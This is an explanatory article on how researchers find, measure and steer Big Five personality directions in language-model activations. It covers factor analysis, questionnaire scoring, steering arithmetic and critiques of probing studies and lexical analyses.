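# Big Five and other personality directions in language model activations

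## What are the Big Five, and what is a direction in a model's activations?

Personality directions are vectors in a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it reads or writes text. Each corresponds to a human personality trait, such as extraversion or agreeableness. Researchers use these directions to detect a trait in the model's internal state and to strengthen or weaken it in the model's output. The traits usually come from the Big Five, the most widely used framework for personality in psychology.

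*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user at a party sees a colleague called Giana standing alone with a drink and asks how to approach her. The unmodified model recommended a friendly smile and a warm greeting. When the researchers pushed the model's activations toward low extraversion and asked again, it advised approaching "quietly and unobtrusively" and waiting for Giana to start the conversation. Pushing toward high extraversion changed very little, probably because the original answer was already outgoing enough. The model again suggested a smile and a hello, with a remark about breaking the ice.

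### From words to five factors

The Big Five come from the study of vocabulary. Psychologists in this tradition start from the lexical hypothesis, the idea that the important differences between people become words, so a language's terms for describing people roughly reflect how people differ. The hypothesis goes back at least to Francis Galton in 1884. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert listed 17,953 such terms in English. In *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, Cutler and Condon (2022) divide the work that followed into three steps: cutting the list down, collecting ratings on the remaining words, and reducing those ratings to a few dimensions.

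Nobody can rate 18,000 words, so researchers have to shorten the list. As of 2022, the largest set that psychologists had analysed contained 1,710 adjectives, rated by only about 300 undergraduates in the United States and Australia. The sets behind the Big Five contained 587 and 435. Usually one or two researchers used their judgement to cut synonyms and words that seemed ambiguous or unfamiliar. Cutler and Condon point to evidence that such choices can change the resulting factors.

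The reduction uses factor analysis. Picture a table with a row for each person and a column for each adjective. People who rate themselves as talkative tend also to rate themselves as sociable and not shy, so those columns rise and fall together. Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved variables that could produce these correlations. It treats a person's rating x on one adjective as a weighted sum:

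x = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + … + λ₅f₅ + e

Here each f is the person's standing on one factor, e is what the factors don't explain, and each λ is a loading, which is how strongly the adjective depends on that factor. If the ratings are standardised and the factors do not correlate, a loading is the correlation between the adjective and the factor. The loadings then predict how two adjectives correlate. For example, if "talkative" loads 0.7 on extraversion, "shy" loads −0.6, and both load near zero on every other factor, their predicted correlation is about 0.7 × −0.6, or −0.42.

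Psychologists name each factor themselves after looking at the words with the largest loadings, and they also use some judgement in deciding how many factors to keep. The table below gives the usual five. The facets, which are narrower components of each trait, follow *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026). The sample statements come from a 50-item questionnaire given to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025).

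| Trait | Facets | Agreement raises the trait | Agreement lowers the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | imagination, artistic interests, emotionality, adventurousness, intellect, liberalism | I have a vivid imagination. | I am not interested in abstract ideas. |
| Conscientiousness | self-efficacy, orderliness, dutifulness, achievement-striving, self-discipline, cautiousness | I am always prepared. | I make a mess of things. |
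| Extraversion | friendliness, gregariousness, assertiveness, activity level, excitement-seeking, cheerfulness | I start conversations. | I keep in the background. |
| Agreeableness | trust, morality, altruism, cooperation, modesty, sympathy | I sympathize with others' feelings. | I insult people. |
| Neuroticism | anxiety, anger, depression, self-consciousness, immoderation, vulnerability | I get stressed out easily. | I am relaxed most of the time. |

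The best-known alternative to the Big Five is HEXACO, which was derived from 449 adjectives and has six factors: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. Several attempts to find the five factors outside Western cultures have failed. For example, the answers of the Tsimane, an indigenous population in Bolivia, fit the five factors poorly.

Classical factor analysis uses ratings of people, while a language model learns from text. Cutler and Condon argue that the original lexical hypothesis was about word meaning, and they ran the analysis on a language model's trait words instead of human ratings. The two kinds of data could disagree, because two words can be close in meaning even if the behaviours they describe don't occur together in people.

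### Scoring a questionnaire

The 50-item questionnaire comes from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) and has ten statements per trait. The respondent rates each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The scorer keeps the rating if the statement describes the high end of the trait, and replaces a rating of r with 6 − r if it describes the low end (a reverse-keyed item). The trait score is the sum or average of the ten resulting values.

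Frising and Balcells had Llama answer questionnaire items in the role of fictional characters. As Logan Roy, the patriarch in the television series *Succession*, it rated "I feel little concern for others" 5 (strongly agree). As Tony Soprano, it gave the same item a 2 (disagree). The item is reverse-keyed for agreeableness, meaning that agreement indicates less of the trait, so the 5 is scored as 1 and the 2 as 4.

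Reverse-keyed items guard against respondents who agree with everything, but they do so fully only when a scale has equal numbers of ordinary and reverse-keyed items. Extraversion has five of each, so a respondent who strongly agrees with all ten scores 3, the midpoint. The questionnaire measures neuroticism in the opposite direction, as emotional stability, with two ordinary items and eight reverse-keyed ones, so the same respondent scores 1.8 and looks quite neurotic. A tendency to agree regardless of content is one reason to be careful with questionnaires given to language models.

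### The five traits correlate in people

The Big Five traits are correlated in human data, although introductions often present them as independent. In *The General Factor of Personality*, Van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker (2010) pooled the correlations between the five traits from 212 samples, covering 144,117 people, and found support for two broader factors, which psychologists call the Big Two. Stability combines agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism, and plasticity combines extraversion and openness.

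*The Relationship Between Trait Emotional Intelligence and Personality* reports trait loadings on two broad factors, stability and plasticity, in a single sample. Neuroticism loaded −0.82 on stability, conscientiousness 0.75 and agreeableness 0.64. Openness loaded 0.85 on plasticity and extraversion 0.69. Scores on the two factors correlated at only 0.19.

Psychologists disagree about whether a single general factor, running roughly from socially undesirable to socially desirable, sits above these two. *The General Factor of Personality as Ego-Resiliency* (Dunkel, van der Linden and colleagues, 2021) compared several models on the pooled correlations, with a measure of resilience added. It used the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit and values above about 0.95 are usually considered good. A model with five independent factors scored 0.54, while a hierarchy with the Big Two in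 the middle and a general factor above them scored 0.97. Van der Linden and colleagues had also found that the general factor correlates with supervisors' ratings of job performance, which suggests that it is more than an artefact of how people answer questionnaires.

Michael Ashton and colleagues deny that any real factor exists above the Big Five or HEXACO, as Van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu (2021) acknowledge in *Is there a meaningful general factor of personality?*. *Five-Factor Personality Inventories Have a Competence-Related Higher-Order Factor Due to Item Phrasing* attributes the factor to the wording of the questionnaires. In slides on the Personality Project site, William Revelle and Joshua Wilt say a general factor "Probably" does not exist. They take 24 artificial variables spaced evenly around a circle, which have no general factor, and show that reversing the scoring of twelve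 produces an apparent one. In the emotional-intelligence sample, too, a single factor explained 38 per cent of the variance in the five scores, but openness loaded only 0.26 on it.

Both camps accept that the correlations appear in the data but disagree about what causes them. Researchers can therefore compare side effects in language models with the correlations in people. If pushing a model toward extraversion also raises its openness, the side effect may simply mirror a pattern found in people. A push toward conscientiousness that also raised neuroticism would contradict the human pattern.

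### Activations, projection and steering

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, for each one. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Banayeeanzade and colleagues used for many of their experiments, the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes an update from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

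A trait direction v is a vector of the same length as the residual-stream vector h. The simplest recipe is a mean difference: average the activations over many texts that express the trait, average them over texts that express its opposite, and subtract. To read the trait, researchers project h onto v. With v scaled to length 1, they multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the products, which gives h·v. A larger result means that h lies further along the direction. To steer, they add a multiple of the direction while the model writes:

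h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes toward the opposite pole.

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Let h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of h onto v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Steering with α = 3 moves h to (3.8, 3.4), and the projection becomes 5. At the layer where the researcher intervenes, the projection onto v rises by exactly α. The projection onto another direction u also changes, by α times u·v, unless u and v are at right angles. The effect on the text is harder to predict because later layers transform the altered vector nonlinearly. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so the model returns to normal as soon as the addition stops.

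Researchers add the vector in different places. Banayeeanzade and colleagues add it at every token, Blas and colleagues only at the tokens of the reply, and Frising and Balcells at the last token of the prompt, in all layers. They also use different scales for the strength α. Frising and Balcells got gibberish when α went above 0.4 or below −0.4. Banayeeanzade and colleagues, who scale their vectors to length 1, steered emotions in Llama 3.1 8B with values of about 3 to 5 in two middle layers, but needed 1,000 to 1,800 for the same kind of intervention in Google's Gemma 3 4B. Blas and colleagues try to address this by measuring α in steps of half the distance between the average high-trait and average low-trait activations. Even a single experiment can be reported on two scales. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) and *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) print the same five replies,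 which range from "kind and respectful" to "full of energy and enthusiasm" as the strength of one learned extraversion feature increases, but the first paper gives strengths from −5 to 5 and the second from −1 to 1.

All of these methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the proposal that a model encodes a concept approximately as a direction in activation space, and that moving the activations along this direction makes the model more likely to express the concept. The first part could be true without the second. A direction might separate high-trait from low-trait texts but have no influence on what the model writes next, so researchers could use it to read the trait but not to steer the model.

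Frising and Balcells use linear directions for their simplicity, but acknowledge that models do not encode everything this way. They suggest that a trait might occupy a small subspace of several dimensions, or that its relation to the activations might not be linear. The facets in the table make the subspace idea plausible, because a model could easily represent assertiveness and cheerfulness separately even though both belong to extraversion.

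### Knowing, portraying and having a trait

"The model has an extraversion direction" can stand for any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

One is that the model represents what extraversion means, in the modest sense that its activations distinguish outgoing from reserved and that it can use the distinction. Any model trained on novels, psychology textbooks and personal advertisements should be able to do this. Frising and Balcells tested their directions on prompts that contained a single trait adjective, and the projections cleanly separated the adjectives for the high end of each trait from those for the low end. Representing the meanings of the words would be enough to produce that result. But the prompts also included an instruction to answer in keeping with the adjective, so the projections may partly reflect the model's preparation to answer that way.

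Portraying an extravert takes more, because the model has to produce what such a person would say in situations the prompt doesn't describe. When Llama played Logan Roy and Tony Soprano, the same weights produced opposite answers about concern for others. Frising and Balcells collected answers for 406 characters in this way and report that the scores fell within the human range. Those scores describe Llama's version of the characters and don't show how Llama behaves when it hasn't been assigned a part.

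The claim that the model itself has a trait is the hardest to support. It implies that the model, without any assigned character, leans in one direction across situations, in both its behavior and its self-reports. Some observations suggest such a lean. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that unsteered models were high in agreeableness and low in neuroticism, and suspect the cause is instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Frising and Balcells remark that ChatGPT often offers unrequested help, while Claude seldom does. They call such differences "personality" for convenience and leave open whether models have a personality in the human sense.

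A trait score from factor analysis places a person relative to other people. To score a model, the researcher has to choose a comparison group, such as other models, fictional characters, or the same model under different prompts. "High in extraversion" means something different for each group.

Successful steering does not show whether a model has a personality trait or only portrays it. In the party example, the model was advising the user, and adding the vector changed the advice. The model may have been acting like an introvert, or it may have been recommending what an introverted user would find comfortable. Neither explanation requires the unsteered model to have been an extravert.

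## How is a trait direction found, and does it detect the trait?

To compute a trait direction, researchers choose which texts to contrast, which token and layer to record activations from, and how to turn the recordings into a vector. Any of these choices can mix something other than the trait into the direction, such as a telltale word in the prompt.

Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky (2024) made an early attempt to find trait directions, described in *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering*. For each of 179 traits, from "introverted" to "sadistic", they wrote a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. They ran an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B on 1,500 tasks from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, using both neutral prompts and trait prompts. Each trait's direction was the mean difference between the two sets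 of activations at layer 18, which seemed to affect the output most. When they sorted the 179 directions into 20 clusters, "compassionate" was grouped with "altruistic" and "empathetic", but "homebody" was grouped with "outgoing" and "sociable".

The weakness of this method is its neutral baseline. Every trait prompt asks the model to play a character, so all 179 directions probably share a component for role-playing. Contrasting an introvert with an extravert cancels most of that component, because the model plays a character in both cases. Later methods therefore tend to contrast opposite poles of a trait.

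### Choosing the texts, tokens and layer

*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the persona vectors pipeline, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A language model writes forty questions likely to bring out the trait and five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other suppressing it. The target model answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the other half are used for validation. The direction is the mean difference in activations between the two sets of answers.

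Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, found that naming a negative trait alone often failed to produce it in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, so they added a fictional character known for the trait, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning". Five characters, ten scenarios and three attempts at each gave 150 candidate answers for each pole of a trait. A second model, the LLM judge, scored how strongly each answer expressed the trait on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers discarded answers that scored between 30 and 70. On a sample of 100 answers, human annotators agreed with one another 76 per cent of the time and with the judge 73 per cent.

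Other researchers supply the text themselves. Blas and colleagues used 1,000 short first-person statements per trait, half for each pole, such as "I like to see the best in others." Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, used 5,000 high-trait and 5,000 low-trait samples per trait from an existing dialogue dataset. Frising and Balcells used characters with graded scores to look for degrees of a trait instead of its presence or absence.

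| Work | Contrast | Tokens recorded | Layer | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allbert and colleagues | trait prompt and neutral prompt | response | 18 | mean difference |
| Feng and colleagues | prompts that encourage or suppress a trait | average over the response | most effective single layer | mean difference |
| Geng and colleagues | characters from opposite poles | average over the response | 20 | mean difference |
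| Blas and colleagues | high and low first-person statements | average over the supplied text | every layer | mean difference, logistic probe |
| Bhandari and colleagues | high and low dialogue samples | last token | weighted by trait | mean difference |
| Frising and Balcells | characters with graded scores | last prompt token, prompt average, response average | every layer | regression, singular value decomposition |

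The token position affects what the direction can capture. Activations averaged over the response include information about the answer's wording, while those at the last token of the prompt reflect the model's state just before it starts to write. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) warns that directions from questionnaire prompts, trait descriptions or final response tokens may capture only the form in which a trait is expressed rather than a pattern of behaviour.

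### Four estimators on one small example

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. High-extraversion texts average (3, 1) and low-extraversion texts average (1, −1). The mean difference is (2, 2), and the midpoint between the averages is (2, 0). Adding half the difference, d = (1, 1), to the midpoint gives the high average.

A new text gives the activation (2, 1). To place it on the scale, subtract the midpoint, which leaves (0, 1), and project the result onto d:

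position = (0, 1)·(1, 1) / (1, 1)·(1, 1) = 1/2

Along the direction, the low average is at −1 and the high average is at 1. The new text's activation projects to 0.5, halfway from the midpoint to the high average. The activation isn't on the line between the two averages, but the projection ignores the part at right angles to that line.

Unlike the mean difference, a logistic probe accounts for how widely the texts scatter around their averages. This classifier estimates the probability that a text is high in the trait as 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)). Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and w serves as the direction. If the scatter within each group is roughly normal and uncorrelated, with a variance of 4 in the first number and 1 in the second, the best weights are proportional to the mean difference divided by the variances, (2/4, 2/1), or (0.5, 2). The second number gets most of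 the weight because it is less noisy. Linear regression, which predicts a graded score as w·h + b, also discounts noisy numbers.

Singular value decomposition (SVD), as used here, ignores the trait labels and finds the direction along which the activations vary most. With equal numbers of high and low texts, that direction lies about 17 degrees from the first axis, compared with 45 degrees for the mean difference and 76 for the probe. The SVD direction is closest to the first axis because the first number varies most, whatever causes the variation. The same data can therefore yield quite different "extraversion directions", and the one that classifies best may not be the one that changes the output most.

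### Fictional characters with graded scores

When Llama answered the questionnaire as each of the 406 fictional characters, Frising and Balcells also had it briefly explain every answer. They used these explanations as a description of the character, then asked Llama to respond to ten Alpaca prompts in keeping with each description. Some prompts, such as describing a difficult decision, left room for personality, while others, such as naming the primary colours, left almost none. At every layer, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score on a trait and fitted a linear regression to predict the scores from these averages.

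A good fit in this regression is little evidence that the direction detects the trait. Each trait score is the sum of ten ratings from 1 to 5, so it can take only 41 values, from 10 to 50. After the averaging, each regression has at most 41 data points, while an activation in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers. With a weight for each of those numbers, least squares could fit almost any 41 scores exactly, including scores shuffled at random.

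The evidence that the directions detect anything is that they separated single trait adjectives that were not used to fit them. An overfitted direction unrelated to the trait would not have done this. The separation was strongest in the middle to late layers. The instruction in the prompts still weakens the test, and sorting adjectives is much easier than sorting ordinary conversation.

The highest-variance directions from SVD had no apparent trait signal. They were almost orthogonal to the regression directions from the last token, and the SVD directions for different traits tended to be similar. One plausible reason is that the activations varied more with other features of the prompts than with the characters' personalities. The SVD directions also did not steer the model reliably.

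Another problem is that Llama scored the characters, wrote the descriptions and produced the activations, so the directions may reflect its own stereotype of an extravert. Frising and Balcells could have used human ratings as an outside standard, because their characters came from an online personality quiz whose volunteers had already rated them. Geng and colleagues did use those ratings, 77.4 million of them from 3.4 million anonymous volunteers. They projected the activations for Wikiquote dialogue from 256 other characters onto their trait directions, and the resulting profiles agreed with the human ratings. This is stronger evidence of detection, because neither the ratings nor the dialogue came from the model. But Wikiquote collects famous lines, and a model that recognised the speaker could use information about the character from its training data.

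### What else a probe can pick up

Blas and colleagues found a clear confound. They recorded activations once with a statement as the model's reply to "Tell me about yourself", and once with "Yes" or "No" supplied as the reply when the model was asked whether the statement described it. They trained logistic probes on 80 per cent of the statements and tested them on the rest, for several personality inventories and every layer of 14 models. Probes on the yes-or-no replies reached perfect accuracy in every case, while probes on the statements reached perfect accuracy in only 0.60 per cent of cases.

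The perfect probes had probably learned to tell "Yes" from "No", as Blas and colleagues conclude. A single error among about 200 test statements was enough to keep a probe from being perfect, so the 0.60 per cent doesn't mean that the other probes failed. But the researchers kept only the yes-or-no probes for their steering experiments. Their best vector was a mean difference computed from the statements, so its advantage over the probes may come as much from the text as from the estimator.

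A useful control is to compare the probe with a simpler method on the same task. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) compared its probes for warmth and competence with a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only which words occur in a text. The probes did better, so they had detected more than vocabulary.

A direction that separates the two poles of a trait may not be specific to that trait. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) searched for sets of activation values in the last layer of Llama 3 8B that distinguish one kind of statement from another. The sets for agreeableness distinguished agreeable statements from disagreeable ones with a precision of 0.997, meaning that nearly all the statements they selected were agreeable. When the alternatives were instead statements high in the other four traits, precision fell to 0.42 for agreeableness but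 was still 0.90 for neuroticism. Every Big Five trait except neuroticism is socially desirable at its high end, so general desirability may be part of what separates the poles of those four traits.

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, tested probes using 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires, which covered the Big Five, empathy, loneliness and other characteristics. They put a student's answers to one questionnaire in the prompt, followed by an item from another, and recorded the model's activation just before it answered. They used ridge regression, a version of linear regression that penalises large weights, to predict the student's real scores on the other questionnaires from these activations. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, 78 of 96 predictions were statistically significant, with an average correlation of 0.29 on students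 left out of the fitting.

A correlation of 0.29 accounts for about 8 per cent of the variance in the scores. It doesn't show that the model inferred anything about the student. The prompt contained the student's answers, and the researchers trained the probe on real scores, so the probe itself could have learned the link between questionnaires. The predicted scores also correlated with one another about 1.7 times as strongly as the students' real scores did. Swapping activations between students reduced that figure to 0.25, which suggests that the probe did use information about individuals. But a test on synthetic data showed that ridge regression alone can inflate such correlations. Hsu and colleagues conclude that their probes can read the information from the activations but don't show whether the model uses it to answer.

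### From a direction to a trait score

A projection has no natural unit, so it can't say how extraverted a model is without some reference points. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, supply them with a method called persona-vector neutral interpolation (PVNI). The model answers a set of questions under prompts that encourage the trait, prompts that discourage it and a neutral prompt. An LLM judge scores the encouraged and discouraged answers from 0 to 100, and the two averages become the ends of the scale. The method then uses activations to find where the neutral answers fall between them:

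c = (neutral − low)·(high − low) / (high − low)·(high − low)

score = low score + c × (high score − low score)

Here "high", "low" and "neutral" are average activations, and the method limits c to the range from 0 to 1. With the numbers from the small example and (2, 1) as the neutral average, c is [(1, 2)·(2, 2)] / [(2, 2)·(2, 2)] = 6/8, or 0.75. The judge scores the discouraged and encouraged answers but not the neutral ones. If it gave the discouraged answers 20 and the encouraged ones 90, the model's score would be 20 + 0.75 × 70 = 72.5.

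Ma and colleagues compared this score with two questionnaires and with a judge's direct scores of open-ended answers. They ran each method on ten sets of prompts. The table gives means and standard deviations, on a 100-point scale, for some of their results with reworded or replaced questions.

| Model and trait | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Judged answers | PVNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
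| Qwen 2.5 7B, extraversion | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, agreeableness | 75.0 ± 5.9 | 88.5 ± 4.2 | 93.3 ± 0.7 | 93.4 ± 0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, neuroticism | 45.0 ± 18.1 | 38.5 ± 9.0 | 28.8 ± 2.9 | 36.5 ± 0.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, neuroticism | 42.5 ± 10.4 | 30.6 ± 8.9 | 12.1 ± 3.1 | 32.1 ± 1.1 |

PVNI had the smallest standard deviation for every model and trait, though for agreeableness it was only slightly smaller than that of the judged answers. The comparison isn't quite even, because the questionnaire variants were rewordings of the same items, while the PVNI variants used different questions about the same trait.

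Stable scores can also be inaccurate, since a method that always returned 50 would be perfectly stable. The means differ widely between methods, and the experiment doesn't show which is right. Llama's neuroticism is 12 when the judge scores its answers directly and 32 when PVNI interpolates. If the judge's scores rose evenly along the direction, these two figures should be close. The paper's theorems supporting interpolation assume that scores change almost linearly for small shifts, which is the point in doubt. Ma and colleagues claim lower variance rather than a calibrated score, and they acknowledge that the judge's preferences affect the absolute values and that neutral behaviour may not lie on the line between the poles.

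### Which layers separate personality

The studies disagree about where in the network personality appears. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) used linear probes to classify 60 questionnaire items by which Big Five trait each one measures. In models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, accuracy rose sharply and levelled off about a fifth of the way through the network.

Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, instead told 11 models to answer as an extraverted, agreeable or neurotic person, and trained probes to identify the instruction. They measured how much the activations reduced a linear classifier's uncertainty about which personality had been requested. For three equally likely personalities, the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10 (the published values fit natural logarithms, though the paper's formula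 uses base 2). Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 0.42 in layers 0 to 3, 0.88 in layers 4 to 7 and 1.04 in layers 8 to 11, then stayed at about 1.10 from layer 12 onward. Because the prompt named the personality, a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction, whether or not the model would follow it.

Cintas and colleagues found the clearest separation in even later layers, the final third of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and IBM's Granite 7B. In Llama, the distance between the centres of matching and non-matching statements rose from about 0.4 in layer 1 to about 27 in layer 31. Most of that increase may be due to scale, because the residual stream usually grows as each layer adds to it. The silhouette score, which compares distances within a group to distances between groups and so does not depend on scale, rose much less, from 0.50 to 0.64 in layer 1, depending on the trait, to between 0.79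 and 0.81 in layer 31.

Harada and Hamada attribute the disagreement to the task. They argue that a model can recognise what a statement is about in early layers but relies on later layers to answer in character. This fits the results of Ju and colleagues reasonably well, but it doesn't explain those of Cintas and colleagues, who also had the model only read statements. The difference in method is a more likely cause of their results. Cintas and colleagues first reduced the activations to their main dimensions of variation, whereas a linear probe can find a small difference among much larger ones. A probe could therefore detect a trait in early layers even if the trait becomes a major source of variation only in later ones.

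Fine-tuning studies also point to later layers, but their evidence is weaker. *Personality Vector* (2025) compared the hidden states of models with and without personality fine-tuning and found that their similarity fell with depth, with larger drops after layer 16. Changes in early layers carry forward and add up, so similarity would fall somewhat even if no layer specialised in personality.

These measurements don't identify the layer at which to intervene. Bhandari and colleagues criticise using layer 18 everywhere, because models differ in depth and different traits produce responses in different layers. They add a tiny amount of each direction at one layer at a time and choose the layer where the next-token probabilities change most. This measures influence directly, but a large change in the probabilities may not reflect a change in personality, so they also check the direction's sign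 against labelled examples.

### Is personality separate from reasoning?

Wang (2025), in *The Geometry of Persona*, claims to have shown that personality occupies its own part of activation space, which would let developers change a model's manner without affecting its competence. The paper's system, the Soul Engine, is built on the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and predicts Big Five scores from samples of a character's text. It learned from scores supplied by another language model, ByteDance's Doubao.

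The experiments don't support the claim. Wang's abstract describes the base model as frozen, but the method fine-tunes its last four layers. The training objective includes a penalty that pushes the five trait directions toward right angles, so their independence comes partly from the training. The penalty applies only to the angles between traits, not to reasoning. Wang says general ability hardly suffered but reports no reasoning benchmark scores.

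Wang's main result is a mean squared error of 0.0113 on trait scores from 0 to 1, which Wang equates with about 99 per cent accuracy. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.11. Wang does not report how much the characters' scores vary, so it is unclear whether that error is small. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.11, predicting the average score for every character would do about as well.

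Finding that the personality and reasoning directions are almost perpendicular would be weak evidence in any case, because two random directions in this model's 896-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of only about ±0.03.

Bhandari and colleagues make a more modest claim, that the traits share a low-dimensional subspace. They take one direction per trait and keep the main components, which preserve over 95 per cent of the variation among the directions. But five vectors can span at most five dimensions, so the subspace was guaranteed to be small. Ju and colleagues report that editing personality lowers scores only slightly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. This is useful to anyone who wants to apply such edits, but it doesn't show that personality and reasoning are separate. A more direct test would measure reasoning after removing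 the personality directions from the activations, and compare it with reasoning after removing the same number of random directions.

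## Does the structure of human personality appear among a model's trait words?

Contrasting extraverted text with introverted text produces an extraversion direction whether or not the model organises personality around extraversion. To see whether the Big Five appear without labels, researchers repeat psychologists' analysis of trait words, using the model's representations instead of human ratings. Different studies have found two, three or five dimensions, or no recognisable traits. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of words and statistical methods.

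### Three factors from 435 adjectives

Cutler and Condon tried this in 2022 with the language models of the time. They mainly used 435 adjectives that Gerard Saucier and Lewis Goldberg had analysed in 1996 and had chosen for familiarity rather than fit with a theory. The adjectives came with 899 sets of human ratings, made up of 507 self-ratings and 392 ratings of people the raters knew.

The model was DeBERTa, a Microsoft model trained partly by filling in blanks. Cutler and Condon gave it the sentence "Those close to me say I have a [blank] [blank] and [adjective] personality", inserting each adjective in turn. The model's vectors at the two blanks encode which words would fit there, which depends partly on the adjective. Averaging the two vectors gave 1,024 numbers for each adjective. The table still has a column for each adjective, but each row is now a position in the model's vector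 instead of one person's ratings. Correlating the columns gives a similarity for each of the 94,395 pairs of adjectives.

Cutler and Condon then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the dimension along which the data vary most, then the one at right angles to it that captures most of what is left, and so on. To compare the components with those from the human ratings, they used Tucker's congruence coefficient. If x and y are the loadings of the same adjectives on two factors, it is

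φ = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

Congruence is the cosine similarity of two factors' lists of loadings. Suppose "kind", "warm" and "punctual" load 0.8, 0.6 and 0 on a human factor. A model factor with loadings of 0.6, 0.8 and 0 has a congruence of 0.96 with it. One with loadings of 0.6, 0 and 0.8 has a congruence of only 0.48, because it loads on "punctual" instead of "warm". By convention, values above 0.95 indicate that two factors are practically identical, and values from 0.85 to 0.94 indicate fair similarity.

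The first three components resembled the human factors of agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness, with congruences of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79, so only the first was a fair match by that convention. Neuroticism and openness did not appear as separate factors. The fourth component mixed them, with high loadings for "emotional" and "melancholic" as well as "philosophical" and "complex". Only seven of the 435 adjectives had their main loading on the fifth.

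The similarities between trait words in the model agreed reasonably well with those in the human ratings. About 75 per cent of the pairs had correlations of the same sign in both, and most of the mismatches involved human correlations close to zero. Cutler and Condon say that about 96 per cent of the statistically significant human correlations kept their sign in the model, but their figures imply at most about 91 per cent. Mismatches among the significant correlations made up 4.5 per cent of all pairs, and fewer than half of all pairs can have been significant, because the median human correlation was 0.069, below the significance threshold of about 0.086 for 899 ratings.

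The three-factor result held under most changes of method. The first three components reappeared with 83 adjectives from a learner's dictionary, with 1,710 adjectives, and with 17,913 terms from Allport and Odbert's list. They also reappeared with seven of eight different sentences, including one about in-laws and one about an arch-enemy. The choice of model mattered more. A version trained to detect toxic comments produced a single factor, and neither neuroticism nor openness appeared as a factor in any of the 18 models.

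Cutler and Condon take the absence of neuroticism and openness, which are also the weakest factors in the human ratings, as a reason to doubt that they belong among the main dimensions of personality. But their absence could reflect how people write, because a component is large only if many words differ along it. When the researchers gave a multilingual model the adjectives in both English and Spanish, the largest component separated the two languages, so a large component doesn't necessarily concern personality.

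### Five dimensions from 100 marker adjectives

In *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024) reported finding all of the Big Five traits. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a personal story, asked for one adjective to describe its author, and recorded the log-probability of each of 100 adjectives as the answer. Doing this for 208 stories produced a table with one row per story and one column per adjective.

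Some adjectives are more common than others. The average log-probability was −5.7 for "introverted" and −20.0 for "unenvious". Suh and colleagues therefore subtracted each adjective's average, so that the table showed only whether a story made the adjective more or less likely than usual. They then applied singular value decomposition. The first five dimensions explained 74.3 per cent of the variance, with a clear drop after the fifth. They matched each of the five to one of the Big Five.

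However, both the columns and the rows of the table had the Big Five built in. Goldberg published the 100 adjectives in 1992 as markers of the Big Five, twenty for each trait. Many are near-synonyms, such as "shy", "timid" and "bashful", or "organized", "systematic" and "efficient". Any method that groups words by meaning is likely to find about five groups in such a list.

The stories came from GPT-4, which was told to write as a character with a given Big Five profile, such as extraverted, agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable and closed to experience. The profiles covered all 32 combinations of high and low on the five traits. The stories differed along five dimensions by design, so any model that could infer personality from them at all would produce a table that varied along those dimensions.

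The detailed results suggest that the stories contributed a good deal. The third column below gives the number of markers of the assigned trait among the 20 adjectives with the most extreme loadings on each dimension. The last column gives the proportion of stories whose score on that dimension had a sign matching the trait level in GPT-4's instructions, where chance is about 0.5.

| Dimension | Trait assigned | Markers of that trait among the 20 most extreme adjectives | Match with GPT-4's instructions |
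|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | extraversion | 12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | openness | 4 | 0.80 |
| 3 | agreeableness | 11 | 0.82 |
| 4 | neuroticism | 7 | 0.73 |
| 5 | conscientiousness | 10 | 0.80 |

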